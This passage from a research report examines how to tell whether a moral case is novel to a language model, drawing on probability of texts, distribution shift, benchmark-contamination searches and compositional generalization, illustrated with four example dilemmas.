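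The result applies even to a perfect density model, so more data would not remove the problem. It also affects Mahalanobis distance, because for Gaussian data a large Mahalanobis distance means a low density. Rotating the axes or changing their units does not affect that distance, but a nonlinear transformation does, and nobody has a moral reason to prefer one layer's nonlinear coordinates to another's.

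Two quantities stay the same when the coordinates change. One is the ratio of two densities at the same point, such as its density among training cases divided by its density among the questions that users send. The change multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. To use this ratio, an analyst must say where the unfamiliar cases are supposed to come from. The other quantity is the probability of a whole region, which the analyst must choose. For example, a tenth of the tiles have sides between 0.1 and 0.2 metres, however the factory records their size.

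### The probability of a text and the probability of a case

A text is one of a countable set of strings, so it has a probability of its own and needs no density. A language model computes it by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

P(text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

Researchers often express probabilities in bits, where n bits stands for a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, because adding is easier than multiplying. If a 200-token description of a moral case averages 3 bits per token under a model, the total is 600 bits. Its probability is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

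A text's probability mostly reflects its length. A bizarre case told in 50 tokens at 6 bits each totals 300 bits, while an ordinary case told in 200 tokens at 3 bits each totals 600, so the bizarre case is 2³⁰⁰ times as probable. Dividing the total bits by the number of tokens removes the effect of length, but the resulting average measures how surprising the prose is. If one clause in the 200-token text introduces an unheard-of consideration and adds 20 bits, the average rises from 3 to 3.1 bits. Ten typos at 5 extra bits each would raise it to 3.25.

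What matters is the probability of the case, which is the sum over all its wordings:

P(case) = P(wording 1) + P(wording 2) + …

The total probability of all wordings of a case can be far larger than the probability of any one wording. Most of the 600 bits encode the choice of wording, such as whether Marta "pulls" or "throws" the lever. If 560 bits encode wording and 40 encode what happens, the case has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A trillion documents of this kind would then contain about one instance. Rewording a case doesn't change this probability, because the total already includes every wording, but it can change measures based on token hulls or distances between activation vectors.

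Nobody can list 2⁵⁶⁰ wordings, but a shortcut exists in principle. For any one wording,

P(case) = P(wording) / P(wording | case),

where the bottom term is the chance that someone describing this case would put it in exactly these words. An analyst could estimate that term by giving a model a summary of the case and measuring how probable the full text then becomes. Small errors add up, though. An error of 0.1 bits per token comes to 20 bits over 200 tokens, which changes the answer by a factor of about a million. The summary also has to fix what belongs to the case and what is only wording.

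That decision largely determines the result. Le Lan and Dinh point out that with discrete data, the way someone draws the categories determines whether similar inputs count as the same or different, which changes their probabilities. Each of the four example cases can be read narrowly or broadly.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Porto tram | Marta diverts a tram in Porto | Someone diverts a vehicle so that one person dies instead of five |
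| Party on Mars | A lie about dinner on a Mars base | A harmless lie that protects a surprise |
| Sperm donation | A father donates sperm to his son | A relative helps a couple to conceive |
| Copied minds | One copy consents for the other | One person consents for another |

A broad reading of a case is always at least as probable as a narrower one that falls under it, so anyone can make a case look rarer by adding details. All four cases are common when read broadly. That seems right for the tram and the party, because the details left out don't affect the verdict. But the broad readings of the donation and the copied minds leave out what makes people hesitate. An analyst who calls these two cases improbable, but not the tram, has to decide first that the donor being the husband's father matters morally and that the Porto setting doesn't.

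### Shifts in the cases and shifts in the verdicts

The joint probability of a case x and its correct verdict y has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

Either factor can change between training and use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* calls it "covariate shift" when only the first changes, and "semantic shift" or "concept shift" whenever the second does. It also counts new classes as semantic or concept shift, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is given a fox.

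If thousands of people moved to Mars, questions about lies told on Mars bases would become common. The verdict on lying about a surprise party would stay the same, so this is a shift in which cases occur. The correct verdict on a case can also shift. Going to work with a mild cough usually isn't wrong in an ordinary winter, but it may be during a deadly epidemic. Text from before the epidemic would cover this question well, but a model trained only on that text would give an outdated answer.

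A novelty measure based only on the case cannot detect the second kind of shift, because the case has not changed. The kind of shift also depends on how much the description includes. If the question mentions the epidemic, the input is different and the shift is of the first kind. Someone who believes that moral standards never change could say that a complete description always has the same correct verdict, so only people's opinions and the correct verdicts on incomplete descriptions shift. Even then, a model learns the verdicts that people wrote down, which can be wrong even for the most common cases in the training text.

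### Improbable inputs, answers and tasks

Low probability is worth measuring only if it predicts mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, using 11 simple tasks with definite answers. Their prediction comes from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

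In a task such as decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. If the model's estimate of that factor is noisy, several outputs seem possible, and the second factor favours whichever is most common as text. One coded sentence said that people's names were "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed".

McCoy and colleagues varied how common the answer, the input and the task were. These are some of GPT-4's results:

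| What varied | Task | Accuracy when common | Accuracy when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Input | Encoding text in the same cipher | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin or a rare variant of it | 42% | 23% |

The probability of the input mattered least, with little or no effect in most tasks. The exception was recalling a public figure's birthday, which the model could know only from having read it. The frequency of the task mattered a great deal. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of the three letter shifts most common online (1, 3 and 13 places), but under 3% for every other shift, although the procedure is the same.

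These results suggest that the probability of a case's exact text would predict moral errors poorly. The probability of the correct answer predicts them better, but using it on a new dilemma requires already knowing the right verdict. Task frequency is more promising. If judging a family donation and judging a trolley problem are separate tasks, then how often each arises in the training text is close to the case probability on a broad reading. However, this is an analogy from ciphers, and solving a cipher doesn't involve weighing competing considerations.

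Models sometimes failed at an unusual version of a task even when they knew the rule. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o similar ciphers. With a plain request and ordinary English, it got 82% right at a shift of 3 and 40% at a shift of 6. When they asked it to write out the table of letter substitutions first, nearly all its tables were well formed, and all of those were correct, but it still got only 10% of the messages right at a shift of 6. Open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters failed almost completely, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of rarity.

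### A model trained to reason

OpenAI trained o1 to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tasks on a preview version. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, rising from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

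Task frequency had almost no effect on the original tests, but some of them had become too easy to show one. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list much more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used more tokens on some rare tasks even where its accuracy was about the same. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second letters. The length of a model's reasoning might therefore show that a moral case is unusual for it even when the verdict does not.

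### Chain of thought in a controlled world

Researchers can only estimate what was rare in the training data of web-trained models. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this uncertainty by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on an artificial language of short letter strings. The language has two basic operations. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCYR into CCYRN. A problem consists of applying two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

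The models got 100% of the full solutions right when the test used the same pairs of operations as training. They got 0.01% right when the pair was new but both operations had appeared in training, and 0% when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training.

The last result is unsurprising, since nothing in the training data showed what the new operation does, so no learner could have worked it out. The 0.01% is more informative, because the data did contain every piece. In that test the intermediate steps were always right, but the final answers were almost always wrong. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the two operations in one order and tested it on the other, the steps were always wrong but the answers were always right, because the order doesn't affect the result. A model could likewise give sound written reasons for a wrong moral verdict, or faulty reasons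 for a right one.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem that bounds the error on test data by the sum of the training error, a sampling term, and 2BΔ. B is the largest possible loss on one example. Δ, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one event. Δ ranges from 0 to 1, and once it reaches one half, the bound is at least B and so rules out no possible error. The theorem therefore allows failure under a large shift but doesn't predict it. It also can't hold for every trained model as stated, because a model that memorized its training examples and got everything else wrong would violate it even with no shift.

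The experiment is strong evidence about models trained on only two operations, but a model trained on the web has learned from an enormous variety of problems, including many that combine familiar steps in new ways. Even in the artificial language, adding the missing kind of problem to the training data at a rate of about 1.5 in 10,000 was generally enough for a model to learn it quickly. A few precedents in a very large corpus might be enough to make a moral case no longer novel in this sense.

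### Models of 2026

Models from 2026 still show the effect when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 well-known riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 people got 50.5% and 80.5% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop.

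Models that reason at length seem less affected, but the direct evidence comes from older models. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a bias towards popular answers in multiple-choice questions that did not shrink as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The bias was weaker, but still present, in the reasoning models o1-mini and QwQ-32B. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have a related weakness that Apple researchers had reported in puzzle-solving. He was talking about Apple's puzzles, so it is still unclear whether rare answers are harder for the strongest models.

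Models can produce answers that are rare or absent in their training text. As Quanta Magazine also reports, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and no training text contained that solution. In programming, success on unfamiliar tasks can depend heavily on the method used. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set 80 problems that the best models solved every time in Python. The same models solved at most about 11% in five obscure languages, though rarity is not the only cause, since these languages are also difficult by design. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) describes a later test with agents that could run code, in which GPT-5.4, one of the models from the earlier test, solved 99.7% of the problems across four of these languages. The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code, then ran the result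 to find their mistakes. A model can also restate a strange moral case in familiar terms, but it cannot run a program to check whether the restatement lost something important.

The riddles also show that a case's own probability is not enough to predict errors. The more closely a model could recite a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A moral counterpart would be a runaway tram heading for five people, with a lever that diverts it onto an empty siding. The right answer is obvious, but a model might answer the famous dilemma instead. The sperm donation case carries a similar risk, because incest is a common subject with a settled verdict. To predict such errors, a measure would have to account for both how rare the case is and how common similar cases with a different verdict are.

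## Whether the training text already contains the case

Researchers can search the training text for a case instead of estimating how probable it is. The case then counts as novel if no training text presents it, in any words. Because the training text is a finite collection of documents, anyone with access to it could in principle check this. In practice, the result depends on how much rewording the search allows.

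### Searching for the same words

Exact search is fast because the tools sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, like dictionary words with the same first letters. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) gave researchers early search access to the training corpus of an existing language model. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the sorted index enough to cover 46 terabytes of web text.

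They used it to check 24 benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models. They split each question into overlapping 50-character stretches, each starting one word after the last, and counted how many appear in the corpus. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% did. In one large filtered web collection, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU exam questions were dirty, compared with 0.4% for MBPP, a set of simple Python programming tasks.

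MMLU includes moral questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reproduces one that asks whether leaving a hotel iron switched on was clearly wrong, and whether abandoning one's family was. Xu and colleagues report that 27.7% of the whole exam is contaminated but give no separate figure for the moral questions, so the contaminated share of those could be much higher or lower.

A long exact match is good evidence that the corpus contains the question, although very short questions sometimes match unrelated text. Finding no match is weak evidence that the case is new, because replacing one word changes every 50-character stretch that includes it. Replacing roughly one word in seven would prevent any match.

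### Allowing small changes

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built a search that also accepts similar words, extra words and missing words. They searched 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text for questions from seven benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the softer search added 36. They read those 36 and confirmed 29 as matches. Of these, 18 had small differences, such as an added comma, and 11 used the same template with different numbers. For example, one test question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus has the same question with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution.

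The search compares texts word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", or one account of a story with another that tells it in a different order. The small number of extra matches therefore doesn't show that reworded questions are rare.

The similarity measure can also match phrases that differ in an important way. It rated "olympics silver medalist" 84.8% similar to "olympics gold medalist", and in a moral case one such substitution can change the verdict. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) lists trolley problems in which the trolley is heading for five lobsters or five sentient robots. Replacing the five people in the standard dilemma with lobsters changes it far more than adding a sixth person does.

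### Searching for the same content

Semantic duplicates share a test item's content but not its wording. Researchers usually search for them by comparing embeddings, here single vectors that each represent a whole passage. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that embedding search flags many texts that are not duplicates, and added a language model to check the candidates.

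In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied the same two-stage search to the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its corpus. They call training on semantic duplicates of test items "soft contamination".

1. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

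2. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they took 100 candidates from the 0.1% of texts whose embeddings were most similar to it. They did this once with the 100 closest texts and once with a random 100.

3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it flagged.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate among the closest candidates for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for 100% of those in MBPP. An earlier exact search had found almost none of MBPP in a different web corpus. The standard methods they tried for cleaning training data would together have removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

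These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. A training item qualifies if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem counts. The judges also accepted items that supply the insight a test problem needs, which is a somewhat looser standard. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs that they classified by type, the two problems look different but have the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Scoring each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

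The judge's mistakes could matter, because a single false flag is enough for an item to count as contaminated. In a hand-labelled sample, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates of some types. For MBPP, however, about 40% of the randomly chosen candidates were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain. For CodeForces, the only false flags in the sample were on pairs in which the training problem solves just part of the test problem, and about 4% of those pairs were wrongly flagged.

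Searching 1% of the pretraining data works well for common programming tasks but would miss most rare moral precedents. If the full corpus contained 10 copies of a case, a random 1% sample would include at least one about 10% of the time. With 100 copies, the chance would be 63%.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP, the logic-grid puzzles in ZebraLogic, and the murder mysteries in MuSR. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. Each mystery is built from a tree of facts, so they could make duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree or by changing facts that don't affect who did it. The table gives accuracy on the half for which the model saw no duplicates. Ranges cover several kinds of duplicate or several sources of similar text.

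| Fine-tuned on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Texts with similar embeddings that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy on the other half by up to 22 percentage points, as much as on the mysteries they duplicated. The model must therefore have learned something about this kind of mystery in general, and not just the answers to particular ones. Semantic duplicates didn't help with the logic puzzles. Those results are hard to interpret anyway, because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.)

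A second experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. For a given MBPP task, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. To apply this rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 ordinary examples in a training set of 10,000 with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was as follows.

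| Model | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The gains of 10 to 11 points are statistically significant in all three models. For Olmo 3, the gap had not appeared after five passes, and part of it arose because the model trained on ordinary data became less accurate. The duplication rate is realistic for MBPP, whose tasks are common, but the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore estimates what would happen if murder mysteries of this kind were as common in training data as simple programming tasks.

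Spiesberger and colleagues call the resulting improvement "shallow generalization" because it extends to new items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The evidence for this limit is weak. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, where Olmo 3's accuracy stayed at about 28 to 30%. Guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The gains on MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, a similar programming benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

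Texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates also produced little or no gain, which suggests that closeness in representation space is a poor substitute for shared content. But the texts closest to the MuSR mysteries weren't very close, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 (1 is the maximum). On MBPP, the advantage of duplicates over merely similar texts was 4.8 points, about the size of its standard error.

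### Moral benchmarks and published commentary

Spiesberger and colleagues did not search for duplicates of any moral benchmark or train a model on them. There is reason to expect many duplicates, since moral tests often reuse published dilemmas. *MoCa* (2023), for example, uses dilemmas transcribed from published papers. If the MuSR result carried over to ethics, training on duplicates of some cases in a moral benchmark could also help a model do well on cases in that benchmark that have no duplicates. Testing the model on a second moral benchmark, in a different format, would help to detect this, provided the model does well enough on it for a gain to show.

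In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced a model's moral answers to its training text using OLMoTrace. This tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data for long, distinctive passages that match a response word for word (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Across 26,382 English responses to moral test questions, only about 3.1% of the model's words matched, and the share was nearly the same for correct and incorrect verdicts. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training data instead of copying it.

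The result is good evidence that the model wasn't reciting its answers. It doesn't show that the cases were new, because the tool searches for the wording of the answer, not for the case in the question, and a model can give a familiar verdict in new words.

Published commentary on a dilemma matters as much as the dilemma itself, because the verdict usually appears in the commentary. A model trained on the commentary may therefore have the answer even if the original text is missing, whereas the dilemma alone would supply only the situation. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general, noting that fragments of solutions and records of discussions can still point to the right answer after developers delete the original questions. Xu and colleagues also traced some exact matches to blogs and papers that quote a test question as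 an example. A philosophy article that restates a thought experiment and argues for a verdict can likewise put both a moral case and an answer to it into the training text.

Commentators on a moral dilemma often disagree, whereas programming solutions that pass the same tests are interchangeable. Finding ten discussions of a case shows that it isn't new, but not which verdict a model would have learned from them. A search should therefore record each matching text's verdict, if it gives one, and the reasons that support it.

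### When two texts present the same case

A search for duplicates needs a definition of a duplicate. For programming tasks, Spiesberger and colleagues could ask whether solving one problem is enough to solve the other. A comparable rule for ethics might be that two texts present the same case if the same considerations count for and against the same act and the people involved have the same roles. Under this rule, names, places and the order of events can differ, and a story told by the person who lied matches the same story told by the person who heard the lie.

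The rule also needs a threshold for how large a difference in strength makes a new case. Five people against one seems to be the same dilemma as six against one, but not the same as one against one. People who disagree about what matters morally will apply the rule differently. For example, someone who thinks sentient robots count as much as people would treat the two trolley problems as duplicates.

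General principles are harder to classify. In programming, a more general problem counts as a duplicate because its solution also solves the special case. If we applied this to ethics without a limit, "do whatever causes the least harm" would be a duplicate of every moral case, and no case would count as new. A reasonable limit is to count a text as a duplicate only if it settles the case without further weighing. "It is fine to fib about dinner to keep a party secret" settles the lie on Mars, but "do whatever causes the least harm" does not, because the reader must still work out which harms are at stake and how they compare.

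Researchers could ask several people to apply the rule to a sample of pairs and measure how often they agree. If a language model then judges the remaining pairs, it should not be the model under test, because a model that overlooks a consideration would also miss that the consideration makes the case new.

### Models whose training data are secret

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Some researchers avoid the problem by studying only models whose training data is public. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched OLMo-2's published training set for every sentence of an unpublished collection of texts, to check whether the model had already seen it. The researchers chose OLMo because they knew of no reliable way to detect pretraining data across all models.

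One way to test a closed model is to check whether it predicts a text unusually well. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), such signals are often weak in modern models, and small changes in wording can alter the result. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other examples from the same dataset. The examples usually raise confidence on a dataset the model hasn't trained on, but can lower it on one the model has memorized. The method clearly separated seen from unseen datasets, but it needs a whole dataset, so it can't test a single dilemma.

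Another approach is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain no new text. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) did this with competition problems. All three models scored higher on the older problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 14.4%. Differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap, since some competitions showed no gap or a reversed one.

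Searching public web text can also help, because closed models probably train on much of it. A duplicate there is good evidence that a closed model trained on the case, but a failed search is weaker evidence that it didn't, since the model may have trained on books, licensed archives or synthetic text that the search would miss.

### New texts about old cases

If a test uses only cases written after the training cutoff, the training text can't contain copies of them, but it may contain older texts with the same content. The mathematics competition AIME 2025 used newly released problems, yet *MathArena* (2025) lists at least seven that resemble questions already posted on public websites. *Seirênes* (2026) treats another mathematics benchmark as newer than the models it tests, but not as guaranteed to contain only new problems.

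Everyday moral problems probably repeat even more, because nobody designs them to be original. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The posts date from early 2025, a period chosen to reduce overlap with training data. The dates help to exclude the posts and their replies, but not earlier quarrels about weddings, rent or in-laws that involve the same considerations.

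Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, went further by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite 22,451 posts from the same forum without its typical language. All the posts were later than the cutoff of the GPT models they used. They then asked the model three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified. The model could not have recognized most of the other posts from memory, so it was presumably responding to their general character. The posts they kept no longer sound like the forum, but the forum could still contain the same dilemmas.

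Writing a new dilemma doesn't guarantee that its content is new. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) introduces four dilemmas written to resemble the structure of an established psychological test. In one, Timmy must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing a bug that threatens customers' privacy. The wording is new, but whether the case is new depends on whether an older story about a promise to a friend and a duty at work counts as the same case.

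### What a search would find for the four cases

The table gives the likely results of searching a large web corpus for each case. An actual search could prove some of them wrong.

| Case | Same words | Slightly changed words | Same case in any words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto tram | No | Possibly, in standard versions | Yes, with many verdicts |
| Party on Mars | No | Unlikely | Yes, if the setting doesn't matter |
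| Sperm donation | Only in text about the test | Possibly | Yes, with guidance and debate |
| Copied minds | No | Unlikely | Possibly, in fiction |

Unlike distance, a search for content puts the party on Mars among the familiar cases, along with the Porto tram.

The sperm donation case is less new than its designers intended. The fertility society's opinion contains both the situation and a verdict. A model trained on news reports about the test will also have seen the dilemma and its intended interpretation.

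The only precedents for the copied minds' situation are likely to be in fiction, so a search must include novels, scripts and amateur stories, which web corpora do contain. Liu, Blanton and colleagues traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from a Tolkien-style story written by an OLMo model, to fan fiction about hobbits. A story about a duplicated mind would contain the case only if one copy consented on behalf of another to something as serious as losing a memory.

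If such a story exists, the case is already in the training text even though nobody has ever faced it. The text may still lack a verdict, because a story can show the copy's consent and the other's regret but leave readers to decide who was wrong.

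## New combinations of familiar considerations, and considerations never met before

If two texts present the same case whenever the same considerations bear on the same act, a case can be new because it combines familiar considerations in a way no training text does, or because it involves a consideration that no training text contains. Suppose a doctor has to break a promise to one patient to warn another. Even if nobody had written about that conflict, a reader would know how much it usually matters to keep promises and to warn people. The reader would have no such knowledge of a consideration that had never come up.

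To tell new combinations from new considerations, an analyst can describe each case as a list of considerations, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent.

### Matching the parts while changing the combinations

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) test how neural networks handle new combinations separately from new parts. They call the basic parts of an example its atoms and the ways they are put together its compounds. They split a collection of examples so that the atoms are about equally common in the training and test sets, while the compounds differ as much as possible. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

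They measure how far two sets differ with the formula

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which penalizes any mismatch in frequency. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. A compound that makes up half of the test set but only 1% of the training set then adds 0.34 to the sum. It would add 0.5 if it were equally common in both sets, and nothing if it were missing from training.

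Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network, including a transformer like today's language models, to translate questions, mostly about films, into database queries. With a random split, all three got more than 95% of the test questions right. When the training and test questions had matching atoms but compounds that differed as much as possible, each network averaged below 20%, despite about 96,000 training examples. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11 to 22% for differences in length. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that accuracy also fell as compound divergence increased in networks designed to handle new combinations.

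The networks' most common mistake was leaving out part of the question. For example, when asked about a "female Spanish film producer", they might ignore "female". A model that ignored one clause of a moral case in the same way could miss the consideration that decides the case.

These networks were small and had no pretraining, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. The method is still useful because compound divergence measures novelty without using the model's answers, and it predicted errors well in this task.

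### A split with three considerations

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) gives an example that suits this method. We learn that an act breaks a promise and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again.

Three considerations make eight possible combinations, which can be split as follows.

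| Set | Breaks a promise | Saves a life | Costs many lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each consideration is present in half of the cases in each set, so the atom divergence is 0. No complete combination appears in both sets, so the divergence between complete combinations is 1. But every pair of considerations is equally common in both sets, so an analyst who counted only pairs as compounds would find no divergence. Keysers and colleagues deal with this by counting compounds of many sizes and weighting them to avoid double counting.

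Now suppose that each consideration has a fixed weight and the weights add up. Say breaking a promise counts −1, saving a life +5 and costing many lives −50, and an act is right if its total is above zero and wrong if it is below. The three stages of the example then total −1, +4 and −46, so the verdict changes from wrong to right and back to wrong although no consideration changes its weight.

If a learner saw the scores of the four training cases, it could work out the weights and get every test case right. The verdicts alone don't determine the second test case, breaking a promise to save a life, even for a learner that knows the weights are added together. The training verdicts are "wrong", "right", "wrong" and "wrong", and the weights −5, +1 and −50 would produce them too. With those weights, breaking the promise scores −4 and is wrong.

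A matched-parts test in ethics is thus fair only if the training data also show how heavily the considerations weigh against each other. Ordinary text often shows this, because people write that one thing is far worse than another. The film questions, by contrast, don't require weighing one consideration against another.

### Directions in which no example varies

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) offers a geometric way to describe considerations that have never come up. It uses the affine hull to divide what this report calls extrapolation in the hull sense into two kinds. The affine hull of the points x₁, …, xₖ is the set of all sums w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ whose weights add up to 1. It is defined like the convex hull, except that the weights may be negative.

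For two nails at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the convex hull is the segment between them and the affine hull is the whole line through them. Ord's three kinds of generalization are then:

- interpolation, for points in the convex hull, such as (1, 0);
- extrapolation, for points outside the convex hull but in the affine hull, such as (6, 0), which has weights of −0.5 and 1.5;
- hyperpolation, for points in neither, such as (2, 3).

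In the split above, the test case (1, 1, 0) requires extrapolation in Ord's narrower sense. It is a weighted sum of the four training cases, with weights of ½, ½, −½ and ½. Suppose a fourth consideration is absent from every training case. All the training cases then have 0 in that coordinate, and no weighted sum of zeros equals 1, so any case with the new consideration requires hyperpolation.

### When examples on a slice help with points off it

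It may seem impossible to learn anything about a direction in which the examples never vary. Ord's ripple example shows how it can be done. Scientists measure a curve very precisely along a straight line and find that its height is

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

The 400 looks arbitrary. But 400 is 20², so the line could be a slice at y = 20 through the surface

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)).

This surface is a pattern of circular ripples, like those around a stone dropped in a pool. Its height depends only on the distance from the centre, and its formula has no unexplained constant.

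The point (7, 24), for example, is off the line. Its distance from the centre is √(49 + 576) = 25. The point (15, 20) is on the line and is also 25 from the centre, so the scientists have already measured the height they need, about 0.99. If they had ignored the new coordinate and used the height at (7, 20), they would have predicted about −0.70.

Heights are harder to predict at points less than 20 from the centre, because no point on the line is that close. Predicting them means trusting the formula at distances shorter than any measured, as well as off the line.

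Infinitely many other surfaces pass through the measured curve, and Ord offers no proof that the ripple is the best of them. Ord suggests that such a guess is reasonable when the whole surface is simpler than the slice and the slice cuts across the surface's structure. The line at y = 20 passes through many distances from the centre and many angles, so it provides evidence that height depends on distance and not on angle. Measurements taken around a circle centred on the ripples would all give the same height and show nothing about the rest of the surface.

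Prior knowledge can also help. People shown one photograph of a tree in autumn can predict that the leaves will fall, even though the photograph shows only one moment, because they have seen other scenes. A language model could likewise judge a new consideration by drawing on training data that doesn't look like moral cases.

### The copied minds as a point off the line

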